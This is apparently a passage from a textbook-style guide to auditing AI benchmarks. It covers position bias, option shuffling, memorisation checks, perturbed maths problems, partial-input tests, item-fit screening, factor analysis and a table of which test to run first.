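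High accuracy also makes position effects harder to find. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. An analyst should therefore include items that the models sometimes fail. Very low accuracy is also uninformative, and *MathRobust-LV* (2025) notes that a weak model's improvement on altered problems does not show that it is robust.

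*Maya a1* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates one step of training. Its models, which choose among options without generating text word by word, answered 270 items with 12 options each, in 24 random orders. The analysis subtracted each item's average accuracy before comparing positions, so that differences in item difficulty would not affect the results.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Items with a changed answer (%) | Gap between best and worst position (points) |
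|---|---|---|---|
| Without option shuffling | 92.3 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| With option shuffling | 92.7 | 10.7 | 1.4 |

The position effect was statistically significant only in the model without shuffling. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, so a leaderboard would not have revealed the difference. Even the model with shuffling changed its answer on about one item in ten, so unstable answers do not prove that a model has a preferred position.

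Shuffling can also reveal memorised items, because a model may remember the published order. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) compared original and shuffled labels for images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 points more accurate with the original order in all four comparisons. The model may have memorised the items, or the original order may happen to suit its strong preference for certain positions. New items in the same format could distinguish these explanations.

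### Experiments on prompts and wording

Changing the instructions seems to have little effect on the accuracy of some strong models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested three models on 400 items from a Ukrainian judicial exam with five different instructions. GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 96.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's between 73.8% and 75.7%, and Amazon Nova Pro's between 57.3% and 61.0%. Replacing the Latin option letters with Cyrillic letters or digits changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

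These experiments changed only the text around the question. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists ways to alter a mathematics problem itself without changing its solution: rephrasing it, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, adding irrelevant information or introducing typos. Renaming variables is the easiest to defend as a purely superficial change. Moving a problem from shopping to chemistry may require new vocabulary, and ignoring irrelevant information is arguably part of mathematical reasoning.

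### Altered numbers in mathematics problems

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 experiment, shows that changing a problem's surface details can easily change its difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models did not really reason. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65% in a harder version.

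Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. Their regression gave each original problem and its variants a shared difficulty, and they resampled whole problems to estimate uncertainty. When they tested each model separately, only eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.

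They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. To adjust for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with the numbers 12, 5 and 30 scores 3.3, and one with 48, 15 and 120 scores 4.9. After the adjustment, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. If the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning and not arithmetic, the part of the drop explained by larger numbers reflects a flaw in the experiment.

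The result does not rule out an effect on the other 12 models. Each model answered the 100 original problems only once. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, those answers alone would give a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the experiment would usually miss a true drop of 5 points. The standard error would be smaller if the model were almost certain to solve some problems and to fail others. Running the original problems many times would have reduced this error.

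The researchers then gave the eight models worked examples in four other formats. For five models, the drop was no longer significant in any of these formats. For Microsoft's small Phi-2, the drop remained when the model solved problems in words but disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which points to arithmetic as the cause. Meta's Llama 3 8B often returned nothing in the new verbal formats, so the format itself caused problems for that model. However, two drops can be the same size even if only one is significant, so a direct test would compare the drops with each other. All these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old, so the experiment is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

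Choosing which problems to alter can also create a false effect. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in problems that a model originally solved. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, and an analyst keeps only those it solved on the first try, its accuracy on them is 100%. On a second attempt at the same unchanged problems, its accuracy would fall to about 80%. The analyst needs that second attempt as the baseline for judging accuracy on the altered problems.

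Replacing the numbers in a problem is still useful for detecting memorised answers, but as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, it also changes the problem's mathematical constraints. The solution to a contest problem may depend on a number being prime or a perfect square, so a random replacement could easily make the problem harder or impossible.

### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test removes something a model should need, such as the question, and checks whether the model still succeeds. In 2018, researchers applied it to tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and found that models could exploit cues in the second sentence alone. Because the test doesn't compare groups, it can find a shortcut that all models share and that therefore produces no DIF.

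Ovcharov's main experiment shows how to run an options-only test. The exam has 11,990 four-option items. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce fewer than one such item on average. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times and showed other models the options for the remaining 8,128.

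| Model | Accuracy without the question (%) | Expected from position habits (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |

The expected score depends on how often the model picks each letter and how often that letter is correct. Llama beat the 25% chance level only because it nearly always answered A, which was correct in 29% of the items. GPT-5.6 showed almost no position bias but still answered over half of the items correctly. Filtering the items with one model therefore did not protect the exam against stronger ones.

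The analyst can avoid estimating a model's position preferences by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores the content of the options, its success rate for each position is the rate at which it picks that position. The four rates therefore add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong the preferences. With the question removed, Sonnet's accuracy on 400 items ranged from 12% with the answer in position A to 65% with it in position D, but averaged 36%, so it was using both position and content.

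It is harder to say which content is responsible. Always choosing the longest option would score only 27.8% on the full exam, so length is not the main cue. Ovcharov suggests that the wrong options often misstate the law, so a model that knows the law can recognise the option that states it correctly. If so, the model succeeds partly through legal knowledge, which the exam is supposed to test, but its success doesn't show that it can apply that knowledge to a question.

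Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the exam was public. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so its training data probably included some of the items. But when the question was removed, it answered those items no better than the rest.

Models that scored higher on a separate set of items were also better at answering from the options alone. The correlation was 0.81, mostly because of two strong models. A DIF analysis will miss the shortcut if this relationship is the same in every model family.

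A partial-input test can show that a model is able to answer without the question, but not whether it uses the same shortcut when it has the question. To find out whether the shortcut affects ordinary scores, the analyst has to change the options in the complete item.

### Item-fit screening

Some suspicious items have the wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses correlations between items to find them. If the total score is a sufficient summary of each AI model's ability, the Rasch model holds, and AI models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest deserves review.

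If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models might choose the correct option and match the key only 5% of the time, while weak models guess and match it 25% of the time. The item then correlates negatively with the total score, but it has no DIF if this happens equally in both groups. An item with DIF can also pass the correlation check, for example if it is 0.8 logits harder for one group but easier for abler models within each group.

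Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Some were grading errors that are visible only in the models' answers. One GSM8K item asked for a total in dollars, and the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such an error could also cause DIF if one company's models tend to write the cents. Scanning software corrupted the answer key of a Thai exam by reading the Thai numeral for seven as three.

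The 84% refers only to items near the top of the list and does not measure how many faulty items the method missed. In a test on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid, no single statistic flagged all 88. The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also acknowledge that sound items can correlate negatively if they draw on very different abilities.

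### Factor analysis without predefined groups

Factor analysis can detect a second ability without dividing the models into groups. *Discovery*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, starts by comparing the patterns in the response matrix with those in random data, because a matrix with few models contains many accidental patterns. With 100 models and 1,000 unrelated items, chance alone would produce a factor that appears to explain about 17 items' worth of variance.

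The next step is to measure how strongly each item relates to each factor. For one factor with a standard deviation of 1 and an item with loading $a$, the correlation is

$$S = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \pi^2/3}}$$

A loading of 1 gives a correlation of 0.48 and a loading of 2 gives 0.74. The analyst can then group items with similar correlations and see what they have in common. This is how OpenEval's creators noticed that the bAbI items clustered by answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four factors in MMLU-Pro that seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects. The researchers revised factor labels generated by GPT-5, so the labels are still interpretations.

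Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied a multidimensional item response model to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. BBQ, a social bias test that developers often count as a safety benchmark, correlated 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Many of its questions require a model to track who did what. The analysis covered only models released by March 2025, and a different mix of benchmarks could produce different factors.

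These methods can find a nuisance that divides models within every company, which a comparison of companies would average out. They can't find a feature that all models rely on equally, because factors come from differences between models. They may also miss a quirk that affects only a few items, which DIF analysis can detect if the groups are large enough. Paquin and Jain add that exploratory factors are products of the analysis, not hypotheses that the data can reject. An analyst who suspects a feature can instead specify beforehand which items should load on it, then test whether that factor model predicts new responses better.

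### Separating capability from format

If every item in a benchmark has the same format, the format affects them all, and a DIF analysis has no unaffected items for comparison. A multitrait-multimethod design, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, solves this problem by measuring several concepts in several formats. For example, a developer could test law and chemistry, each with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

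Suppose that half of the variance in each score comes from the subject, 30% from the format and the rest from chance, and that these influences are unrelated. The two law tests would then correlate at 0.5 despite their different formats, while the law and chemistry tests in the same format would correlate at only 0.3. If the format accounted for half of the variance and the subject for 30%, the two correlations would swap, and scores would depend more on how well models handled the format than on what they knew.

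In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, as reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed with each other as closely as with others of their own kind. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or scoring format were more similar than benchmarks that shared a concept. BBQ's accuracy score again followed reasoning more closely than it followed other measures of bias, which supports Ai2's result with a different set of models.

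Existing benchmarks differ in many ways, so these correlations can't prove that format caused the similarity. Writing the same questions in both formats and giving them to the same models would provide stronger evidence, although producing an answer can require more than recognising one.

### Which test to run first

DIF analysis is most useful for finding unexpected differences between groups in existing results. The other tests are better starting points for several common suspicions.

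| Suspected problem | First test to run | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that all models share | Partial-input test, with the right answer in every position | Models beat chance without the question, and their accuracy on complete items falls when an editor removes the cue but not after a control edit |
| A shortcut that one group uses more | DIF test on a bundle of items with the feature, using anchors without it | Removing the feature lowers the focal group's log-odds more than the reference group's, and the DIF nearly disappears |
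| Contamination | Comparison of published items with new items of the same content and difficulty | Models trained after publication have an extra advantage on the published items that earlier models lack |
| An effect of answer or prompt format | The same questions in two formats, with versions assigned at random | Results change with the format across several subjects, although experts agree that both versions require the same capability |
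| A faulty item | Item-fit screening, followed by expert review | Reviewers find a wrong key, an ambiguity or a grading error, and the corrected item correlates positively with the rest |
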